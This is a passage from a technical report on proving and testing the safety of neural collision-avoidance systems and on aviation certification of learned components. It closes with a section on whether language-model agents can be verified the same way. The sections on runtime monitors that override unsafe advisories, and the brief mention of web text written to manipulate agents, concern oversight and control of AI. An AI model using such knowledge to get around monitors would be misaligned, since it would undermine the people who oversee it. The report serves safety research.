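where $\alpha$ is the risk they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a risk of 5%, $\eta$ is the 95th smallest error. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds $\eta$ is at most 5%.

A reachability program can then treat $\eta$ as a firm limit. Geng and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true state stays inside the resulting reachable sets for the whole run. If $\eta$ were 2 metres in the taxiing example, an aircraft starting within 5 metres of the centreline would be within 4.4 metres after one step and 3.92 after two, and this limit would eventually approach 2 metres.

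Using the largest error in each run also reduces the number of runs needed. If each time step had its own limit, a total risk of 5% split over 100 steps would leave 0.05% for each, and the formula would need at least 1,999 runs to give any limit. With one limit for the whole run, 19 runs are enough.

A single limit can be too loose, because perception errors depend on what the system is doing; a camera image may blur at high speed, for instance. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, each with its own limit $\eta_i$ and its own share $\alpha_i$ of the total risk. They use an optimisation program to choose the regions, and give more of the risk to those with large errors. A region whose share is 1% needs at least 99 runs. In tests on a simple simulated car that climbs a hill and on a racing car with lidar, this method gave much smaller reachable sets than one that varied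 the limit over time.

The probability is an average over all runs, including easy ones. If 5% of runs took place in the dark and all of them exceeded the limit, a 95% guarantee could still be correct but would be useless to someone about to taxi at night.

Combining the two methods also limits the guarantee to the length of the recorded runs. The barrier function is meant to cover unlimited time, but it does so only if the error stays within $\eta$ forever, and 30-second runs provide no evidence of that.

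Above all, future runs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller, mix of starting states and sources of error. A limit measured on the racing car with the hallway's reflective surfaces covered would not have applied with them uncovered, when the car crashed four times as often.

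## What millions of simulated encounters can show

Simulation is the standard way to assess a collision-avoidance system. Its results apply only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample, which is also true of the error limits that Geng and colleagues measured.

### Drawing encounters from a model

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used an encounter model that their institution, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had built from nine months of US radar data. The data covered more than 24 million flight hours and contained 393,077 encounters.

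As the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues explains, such models usually consist of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables. The first network produces the starting situation. For example, a program might draw an altitude and then a speed common at that altitude, since aircraft tend to fly faster higher up. The second network uses the present state to draw the next one, and the program repeats this step until the encounter ends. Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one maneuver per encounter, but in the Lincoln Laboratory model an aircraft can change its turn rate or climb rate at any time.

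If air traffic controllers are in contact with the aircraft, the two flight paths depend on each other, so the model samples them jointly. For aircraft flying by sight, it samples each path separately. New types of aircraft have no radar record, so the modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

### The risk ratio

Engineers simulate the encounters with and without the system and compare the results. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, define the risk ratio as

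$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters. Without TCAS, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0030 per encounter. With TCAS version 7.1, the risk ratios were as follows.

| Situation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.59% |
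| Both aircraft have TCAS but one pilot does not respond | 9.61% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% |

In the first situation, 500,000 ordinary draws would contain only about 24 near mid-air collisions, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which samples dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and gives each a smaller weight in the result. If a type of encounter makes up 1% of real encounters and 20% of simulated ones, each simulated encounter of that type gets a weight of 0.05.

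The risk ratio measures a system's average benefit well, and simulation is a good way to compare two systems on the same traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces such a comparison between TCAS and a version of ACAS Xa.

| Set of encounters | Number | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 6.0 million | 0.00022 | 0.00017 |
| A second, larger set | 75.2 million | 0.00044 | 0.00036 |
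| Encounters that test late reversals of an advisory | 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

ACAS Xa had fewer near mid-air collisions in all three sets. But its probability of a near mid-air collision was about 100 times higher in the third set than in the first, so such a probability means little without knowing the encounter model used to estimate it.

The risk ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen. Espindle and colleagues found one encounter per 61 flight hours in the United States, compared with one per 431 in Europe. Their model gave lower risk ratios than the European one, partly because more of the US aircraft were flying level, which makes the intruder easier to track. But near mid-air collisions per flight hour were more frequent in the United States.

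A low risk ratio can also hide near mid-air collisions that the system causes. Suppose that 3,000 of a million encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 300 do with it, for a risk ratio of 10%. The system may have prevented 2,700 and caused none, or it may have prevented 2,900 and caused 200. Espindle and colleagues report the near mid-air collisions that the system failed to prevent (unresolved) separately from those it caused (induced), but the ratio combines them.

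### Random encounters against the backward search

Bak and Tran's example of this danger is the tail chase, in which the system turns the ownship into the intruder's path. They also tested whether random simulation would have found the collisions they found by searching backward. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the aircraft approaching each other vertically. The intruder started just outside the system's range, and every speed and direction was equally likely. As in the search, the sensors were perfect and the intruder flew straight.

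| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by the search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

Most of the simulated same-altitude collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. The paper's prose reverses the two, but its numbers and examples are clear. The slowest intruder in a simulated collision flew at 927.6 feet per second, while the search found a collision with one flying at 390.1. At least one of the simulation figures must be wrong, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 147.5 for the intruder's speed, but with an average of 998, a minimum of 927.6 and a maximum of 1,200, it could be at most about 119.

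Bak and Tran don't report a risk ratio, but geometry gives a rough one. If both aircraft fly straight from about 62,000 feet apart in random directions, the probability that they pass within 500 feet of each other is

$$\frac{\arcsin(500/62{,}000)}{\pi} \approx 0.0026.$$

That would be about 3,900 collisions per batch without the system, or somewhat fewer if the simulation checks for them only once per second. With the system there are 17 per batch, so the risk ratio is roughly half a percent. The system looks excellent by this measure, even though the speeds in the tail chase, 114 and 1,100 feet per second, are close to the averages for the simulated collisions.

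### What it means to find no collisions

For encounters with changing altitude, most testers would have run a whole batch without seeing a collision. If each encounter independently ends in a collision with probability $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ encounters is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, the chance that a batch contains none is $e^{-0.07}$, or about 93%. A tester would need about 64 million encounters, more than 40 batches, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

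The same formula shows what a tester may conclude from a batch without collisions. If $p$ were large enough, a clean result would be very unlikely. Setting its probability to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For 1.5 million encounters, that is two in a million. Bak and Tran measured a rate of about one in 21 million over all 100 batches, so the bound would have been correct, but it would not have justified saying that the system never causes a collision.

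The bound applies only if the trials, whether aircraft encounters or simulated tasks for a language-model agent, are drawn from the same distribution as the cases of interest. Bak and Tran drew all speeds with equal probability. A slow drone flying mostly among fast jets would meet the dangerous combination far more often than their simulated ownship did, and its collision rate could be well above the bound.

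The bound also applies only to the system the engineers tested. Retraining a network can change its advisories anywhere in the input space, including where the old version did well, so the engineers have to restart the count of clean encounters.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They cite a calculation that even a system failing at exactly this rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

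By the $3/n$ rule, showing this rate with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculate the average test time needed to produce one failure.

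| Copies tested at once | Expected duration (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the observer knows nothing else about the program, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

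After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as experience with similar programs, can make an observer more confident. But in this example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program will typically last a million hours has to believe nearly that before the test begins.

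Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging of six programs and estimated that finding just the last bug before each program met the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

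Simulated encounters avoid part of this difficulty because they skip the hours when no other aircraft is near. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test it much faster than real time. At one encounter per 61 flight hours, one failure per billion flight hours is about 6 failures per 100 million encounters. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing that rate requires about 50 million encounters without a failure, fewer than in the largest comparison of ACAS Xa and TCAS.

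ACAS Xa could not have passed such a test, since that comparison contained about 27,000 near mid-air collisions with ACAS Xa in use. It doesn't need to, because a last layer of protection is useful if it prevents most of the collisions that the other layers miss. But even 50 million encounters without a near mid-air collision would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulated pilots or sensors behave differently from real ones, simulating more encounters will make the estimate more precise without correcting the resulting error.

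### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation uses nearly all its computing time on encounters that end safely. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches directly for failures and favours the most likely ones. They were part of the team validating ACAS X and applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa.

In their simulator, chance determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory, and how they turn even when they are. A search program controls these choices by setting the seed of the random number generator at each step. It then scores the resulting encounter:

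$$\text{score} = \sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if it ends in a near mid-air collision,}\\ -d & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the likelihood of the pilots' choices at step $t$, $R$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The distance term guides the search toward closer encounters before it has found a failure. The logarithms give more likely encounters higher scores. For example, two choices with probability 0.1 each together add $-4.6$ to the score, while one choice with probability 0.001 adds $-6.9$. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more time on branches that have scored well, while still trying new ones.

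Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its advisory but before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first maneuvered against the advisory, or suddenly climbed or descended toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Most of the failures occurred only when several such factors combined.

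With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 starting situations, and some of these exposed a weakness in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about who should climb and who should descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level while they go around it. In those cases, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

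The researchers also searched for encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 in which ACAS Xa had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not, and 39 with the opposite result. ACAS Xa often failed because it alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common such encounters are, which can't be inferred from a list of failures.

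The search chose the pilots' actions to produce failures, so its 18% success rate does not measure how often ACAS X fails. The other 82 searches do not show that those situations are safe, because the program may have missed a failure. Researchers have since used the method on autonomous cars and large language models, according to the review by Katz and colleagues.

### What simulation includes that proofs leave out

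Simulations can include sensor noise, late pilot responses and turning intruders, which many of the proofs leave out. Lee and colleagues left out sensor noise but ran the compiled ACAS X program, which they obtained from the Federal Aviation Administration. Their tests therefore covered how the program tracks the intruder and coordinates with other aircraft, as well as how it chooses an advisory.

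Simulation can also show how much a fault matters. The first set of small neural networks had about 25% more simulated near mid-air collisions than the lookup table, far too large a difference to be chance in 10 million encounters. These networks also reversed their advisories more often, which led Julian and colleagues to discover that the online costs no longer worked as intended. The final networks had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. If the samples were independent and equally weighted, a difference that small could easily be chance.

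Including everything in a simulation makes the cause of a collision harder to identify. Bak and Tran point out that when a noisy simulation ends in a collision, the noise may have caused it rather than the system. The collisions they found occur with perfect sensors and pilots, so noise can't be the cause.

Simulated pilots may also respond to advisories better than real ones. Kuchar and Drumm report that in eight months of radar monitoring around Boston, only 13% of pilots who received a climb advisory responded as TCAS assumes, by starting within five seconds and reaching 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have used large sets of encounters but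 given limited attention to sensor errors and variation between pilots.

Modelling revealed a serious flaw in TCAS before the flaw contributed to a fatal accident. According to Espindle and colleagues, researchers in Europe discovered in early 2000 that TCAS could fail to reverse its advisories when an encounter was getting worse. In the fatal accident, at Überlingen two years later, the system on one aircraft kept predicting that the pilots would climb as advised, although they were descending, so it never reversed the advisory. Kuchar and Drumm report an estimate that this problem could cause a mid-air collision in Europe once every four years.

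Version 7.1 of TCAS included a correction for a flaw implicated in 71 deaths. In the simulations where one pilot does not respond, the upgrade reduced the risk ratio only from 9.85% to 9.61%, so anyone who looked at that ratio alone would hardly have noticed the correction.

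## What was certified and flown

ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on large airliners, is in service and chooses its advisories from tables of scores. The versions for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu, have published standards and also use tables. As of late 2026, no neural version of any of the three appears to have regulatory approval.

### The standards and the evidence behind them

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish the standards that manufacturers build to.

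| System | Intended for | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | large airliners | DO-385 / ED-256 |
| ACAS Xu | unmanned aircraft with a wide range of sensors and performance | DO-386 / ED-275 |
| ACAS sXu | small drones | DO-396 |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts ACAS Xa, and the International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines update their avionics. A European Union regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS with version 7.1 of its logic. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. The regulation took effect on 10 March 2025, and FlightGlobal calls it the first major change to these rules since 2015.

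The ACAS Xu standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), is 1,810 pages long and leaves manufacturers little freedom. Its second volume specifies the required algorithms in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers must also follow DO-178C, the general standard for aircraft software, and run a test suite that compares their equipment's outputs with expected results.

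The standard describes a few optional changes, such as stretching or shrinking the region in which the table gives alerts. The test suite doesn't cover these changes, so a manufacturer that makes one needs its own safety case, a documented argument that the changed system is safe. Replacing the table with a network is a larger change and would presumably need a safety case too. A network might also fail the standard tests. The 50 ACAS sXu networks that Irfan and colleagues analysed gave a different advisory from the table in 5.6% of the table's states.

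Small drones may have another route. ASTM F3442-25, a standard listed by ANSI, sets safety thresholds for avoiding crewed aircraft but doesn't prescribe a design, so a neural system could in principle meet the thresholds without reproducing an existing table.

EUROCAE describes the evidence for ACAS Xu as hazard analysis, stress testing, and safety and operational validation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research programme, updated the surveillance requirements for ACAS Xa using fast simulations and traffic data recorded during flight tests in Europe and the United States.

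EUROCAE's list does not include formal proof, but the work of Jeannin and colleagues contributed to the development of ACAS Xa. Their safe regions don't depend on a particular version of the table, so the developers could use them to check later versions. Proof used this way helps engineers find faults, but the case for approval depends mainly on other evidence.

The flight tests also used tables. Julian and Kochenderfer mention demonstrations of ACAS Xu on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana. Irfan and colleagues reported that engineers had flight-tested the table version of ACAS sXu and planned to test the neural version in flight too. The 50 networks take up only 792 kB.

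### What regulators ask of a learned component

Aviation software has an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, and higher levels require more evidence. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

Much of that evidence assumes that people wrote the software from requirements. For conventional code, testers measure how much of the program their tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can exercise every unit of a neural network, so a score of 100% is almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

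The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a series of concept papers, which guide companies before binding rules exist. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA says it already required companies to apply the earlier papers in certification projects, through special conditions attached to each project. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

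EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set out general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal would write those specifications into the regulations for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026.

The FAA started from individual projects instead. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the agency favours existing certification methods wherever they work and begins with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, whose networks stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. The first approvals will cover only learned systems.

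In an early project that closely resembles the compression of ACAS Xu, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and training process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing requirements.

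The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a machine-learning standard that both regulators could accept, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft that covers only level C and below, and only networks that developers train with known correct answers and then leave unchanged. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

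Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially exclude learned components at levels A and B. A collision-avoidance network could well fall into one of those levels, because a wrong advisory can turn a safe encounter into a collision, as in Bak and Tran's tail chase. If it did, the first version of the joint standard would not apply to it, however strong the proofs about it were.

### Where a proof counts

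EASA calls the evidence it wants "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. They must also define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

A proof about a network can support some of these requirements but not others.

| Requirement | Typical evidence | What a proof can contribute |
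|---|---|---|
| The network behaves as intended in its operating domain | tests on independent data | properties that hold for whole ranges of inputs |
| Small changes to the input don't cause large errors | tests with noise and unusual conditions | local robustness |
| Training data are correct and representative | checks on collection, labelling and coverage | nothing directly |
| The network on the aircraft behaves like the trained one | comparison of the two versions | an answer only if the proof covers the deployed arithmetic |
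| The system stays reliable in service | recorded data, incident reports, checks for changing conditions | nothing directly |

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They showed that the methods could help assess the network's robustness and whether it behaved as intended. But maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so this use differs greatly from issuing an advisory in the last seconds before a collision. They also concluded that the tools still need to scale better.

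*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives. This leaves room for formal proof, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list among the methods regulators are exploring. They also report the FAA's concern that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a network instead of on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed system, including its expected error and its sensitivity to input changes. A proof fits this approach well because it applies to a particular finished network, regardless of how developers trained it.

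The data requirements should be unusually easy to meet for the ACAS X networks. Their training data come from a table with an answer for every grid point in the operating domain, while the camera networks for taxiing aircraft were trained on a limited set of images. Defining the operating domain would also settle how to treat some known failures. Three of the four collisions Bak and Tran found involve intruders faster than the limit in the published standards. A developer could exclude those speeds, but would then need to show that the system never encounters them or handles them in some other way.

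Monitoring after approval is a separate requirement. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a company will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Monitoring can reveal that a dynamics model was wrong, but possibly only after an aircraft has encountered the situation the model left out.

### Checking each advisory in flight

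Engineers can also base the guarantee on a runtime monitor, which checks each advisory before the aircraft follows it. If the monitor cannot show that the advisory is safe, it issues a backup advisory instead. The engineers then have to prove properties of the monitor and the backup, but not of the network.

Monitoring the equipment or the inputs doesn't replace checking the advisory itself. ACAS Xu already has to check its own operating integrity continuously, but equipment that is working correctly can still issue a bad advisory. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a report covering a network for spotting other aircraft, discusses ways to detect inputs unlike the training data, but a familiar input can also lead to a bad advisory.

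Let $B$ be the set of states from which the backup is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision. Suppose that the system starts in $B$ and that the network proposes an advisory every second. The monitor then does the following:

1. It calculates every state the aircraft could reach during the next second if they followed the proposed advisory.
2. If none of these states is a near mid-air collision, and every state possible at the end of the second is in $B$, it accepts the advisory.
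3. Otherwise it issues the backup immediately.

An accepted advisory leaves the aircraft in $B$, so the backup will still work one second later. If the monitor rejects an advisory, the aircraft are still in $B$, and the backup avoids the collision from there. This argument applies every second, even if the network's advisories are random.

Jeannin and colleagues treat "clear of conflict" as safe in the ACAS Xa table only if some other advisory would still be safe after an extra second of delay. They applied this condition to the table before flight, but a monitor could apply it to a network during flight.

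In a hypothetical encounter, an unmanned aircraft flies toward an intruder at the same altitude. Both fly level, the gap is closing at 500 ft/s, and the network's proposed advisory is "clear of conflict". The backup is to start climbing immediately, accelerating at 8.05 ft/s² to a climb rate of 25 ft/s.

During a second of "clear of conflict", the model allows the aircraft to accelerate up or down at a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². In the worst case for a climb, it accelerates downward. It loses 5.4 feet and is descending at 10.7 feet per second when the backup starts. If $T$ is the time left until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the ownship's height above the intruder at that point is at least

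$$25(T-1) - 5.4 - \frac{(25+10.7)^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25(T-1) - 84.7.$$

This must be more than 100 feet.

| Seconds left | Guaranteed height if the climb starts one second later (feet) | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | accept "clear of conflict" |
| 9 | 115 | accept "clear of conflict" |
| 8 | 90 | climb now |

With eight seconds left, waiting another second could make the climb too late, so the monitor starts it. The previous check showed that a climb starting at this moment gives at least 115 feet. A descent as the backup would give the same figures because the situation is symmetrical.

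### What the monitor costs

The monitor can only check the state it receives from the sensors. If the intruder is 50 feet higher than measured, the guaranteed 115 feet of separation becomes 65, and the aircraft can have a near mid-air collision even though the monitor worked as designed. To allow for an error of up to 50 feet, the monitor must require 150 feet of measured separation instead of 100, so it would start the climb with ten seconds left instead of eight. Errors in the closing speed would require a further margin because they change $T$.

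The backup must also be safe from the moment the monitor switches to it. An automatic aircraft might respond almost immediately, but Jeannin and colleagues allow a pilot up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory, during which the pilot may accelerate the wrong way. With this delay, the monitor in the example would have to start the climb with 37 seconds left. If an encounter begins with less time than that left, there may be no safe backup, and the monitor's guarantee does not apply.

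Early intervention leads to false alarms. In the automatic example, an aircraft that stayed level could wait until six seconds were left and still climb 111 feet above its original altitude. The monitor acts two seconds earlier because it has to allow for the worst drift. If a monitor applied Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions to the ACAS Xa table, and pilots responded after three seconds, it would overrule the table at the 2.3% of grid points where they found counterexamples. Some of those interventions would be unnecessary, because ACAS X would have corrected its advisory in time.

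Simpler safeguards can work with less intervention. Julian and Kochenderfer's rule against a second reversal in VerticalCAS, for example, needs no backup controller. But they had to analyse the networks together with the rule, so the guarantee still depended on the networks.

Another option is to use the original table as the backup. Storing the whole table would defeat the purpose of compression, so Christensen and colleagues store only the correct advisories for states where the network is wrong. The ACAS sXu networks are wrong in 5.6% of 121 million states, so they would need about 6.8 million corrections. At four bytes each, enough to identify the state and the correct advisory, the corrections would take up 27 MB, over 30 times as much as the networks. Storing just the best advisory for every state would take about 45 MB, so the networks and corrections together would save much less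 space than the networks alone. Neither option keeps all the exact scores that ACAS X uses to average over uncertain states.

It is also unclear how much a monitor would help a network gain approval. Under EASA's current approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers can't treat a learned component as less critical just because it is part of a larger system, so the component must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. A proved monitor might justify a lower level for the network behind it, but the developer would have to make that case in the safety assessment.

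## Can a language model be verified in the same way?

A language model is also a neural network, so a guarantee about one would have the same form as a guarantee about ACAS Xu: for all starting states in S, and all behaviour that M allows, property P holds. But S, M and P are much harder to define for a language model.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent's commands and their results become part of this text.

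| | ACAS Xu network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | five numbers, each within a known range | text of almost any length |
| Size | 13,305 parameters | billions of parameters or more |
| Outputs | one of five advisories | any text, including programs and commands |
| Property | at least 500 feet of separation | "does no harm" |
| Environment | equations of motion for two aircraft | people, websites and other software |

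### What more computing power could change

Size is the obstacle that more computing power would help with most. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 500,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, calls even a model of a few billion parameters far too large for current verification tools. But the size limit has risen before. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2.

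Each of those proofs covers only small changes to one photograph, and covering a wide range of texts is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs, but also because the relevant inputs are hard to define. Five 32-bit numbers have about $10^{48}$ combinations, yet verifiers can cover them because a range such as "250 to 400 feet" describes a set of real situations. No such range describes all ordinary requests, or all web pages that try to mislead an agent. Even a one-token change, such as adding "not" to an instruction, can reverse the meaning. As with camera images, someone has to define the set of inputs before a verifier can cover it, however fast the computer is.

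Harm is harder to define exactly than the distance between two aircraft. Engineers can measure 500 feet, but whether an agent's output is harmful can depend on context. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A narrower property, such as "the agent never deletes a file outside the project folder", can be exact.

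Translating a requirement into formal language can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. The review rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies. Better models may translate more accurately, but someone still has to check that the translation matches the intended requirement.

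An agent's environment is also harder to describe than an aircraft's. A dynamics model can use the limits on how fast an aircraft can turn or climb, but a website can return any text, including text written to manipulate the agent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that shielding, which corrects unsafe actions, requires known dynamics, which the environments of language-model agents lack.

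Verification also has a mathematical limit for agents that write and run programs. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A sound verifier therefore cannot also be complete for every program an agent might run, however fast the computer. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this limit applies to the general problem, and people can still prove particular programs safe.

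### What researchers have proved about transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks with "attention" layers that let each token draw information from other tokens. Local robustness is the easiest property to carry over from earlier work. For example, a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative should give the same label when someone replaces a few words with synonyms. As in Neurify, the verifier computes bounds on each layer's output, but it must also bound attention.

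Attention calculates a weighted average. If token $i$ has value $v_i$ and score $s_i$, the result is

$$y = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

Softmax is the function that turns the scores into weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens the bounds in transformer proofs by optimising this function exactly.

Suppose three tokens have values 4, 1 and 0, and the allowed synonyms let each $e^{s_i}$ vary from 1 to 2. (In a real transformer, each value is a long list of numbers.) The simplest method bounds each token's share of the total weight separately. A share is at least $1/(1+2+2) = 0.2$ and at most $2/(2+1+1) = 0.5$, so $y$ lies between 1.0 and 2.5. These bounds are loose because the method doesn't require the shares to add up to 1.

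The slope of $y$ gives exact bounds:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\,(v_i - y).$$

Raising a token's score raises the average only if the token's value is above the average. So at the maximum, every token with a value above $y$ has its highest score, and every token with a value below $y$ has its lowest. Since $y$ isn't known in advance, the verifier sorts the tokens by value and tries each possible cut-off.

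| Values of the tokens given their highest score | $y$ |
|---|---|
| none | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 4 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| 4, 1 and 0 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The maximum is 2.25, and starting from the lowest value instead gives the minimum, 1.2. If the proof requires $y$ to stay below 2.4, only the exact bounds are tight enough to show it. For 1,000 tokens, the verifier tries 1,001 cut-offs instead of $2^{1000}$ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

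The values can vary too, so the verifier uses the upper limit of each when calculating the maximum. The attention scores come from multiplying two uncertain quantities, which requires further approximation. The verifier then passes the resulting bounds to the next layer. The property holds if, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for the other. The approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines the approximation to tighten the bounds.

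Such a proof can cover many texts but only a tiny share of all possible ones. If each of a review's ten tokens has four allowed replacements, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the review. These make up one part in $10^{40}$ of all ten-token texts.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties of part of a network about the size of GPT-2. The researchers replaced one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. They then adjusted the network under a constraint meant to keep it from developing new ways around that program. For 1,280 fixed prompts, they proved that the resulting three-connection circuit makes the same choices as the reference program, and that small changes to the network's final internal values don't alter those choices.

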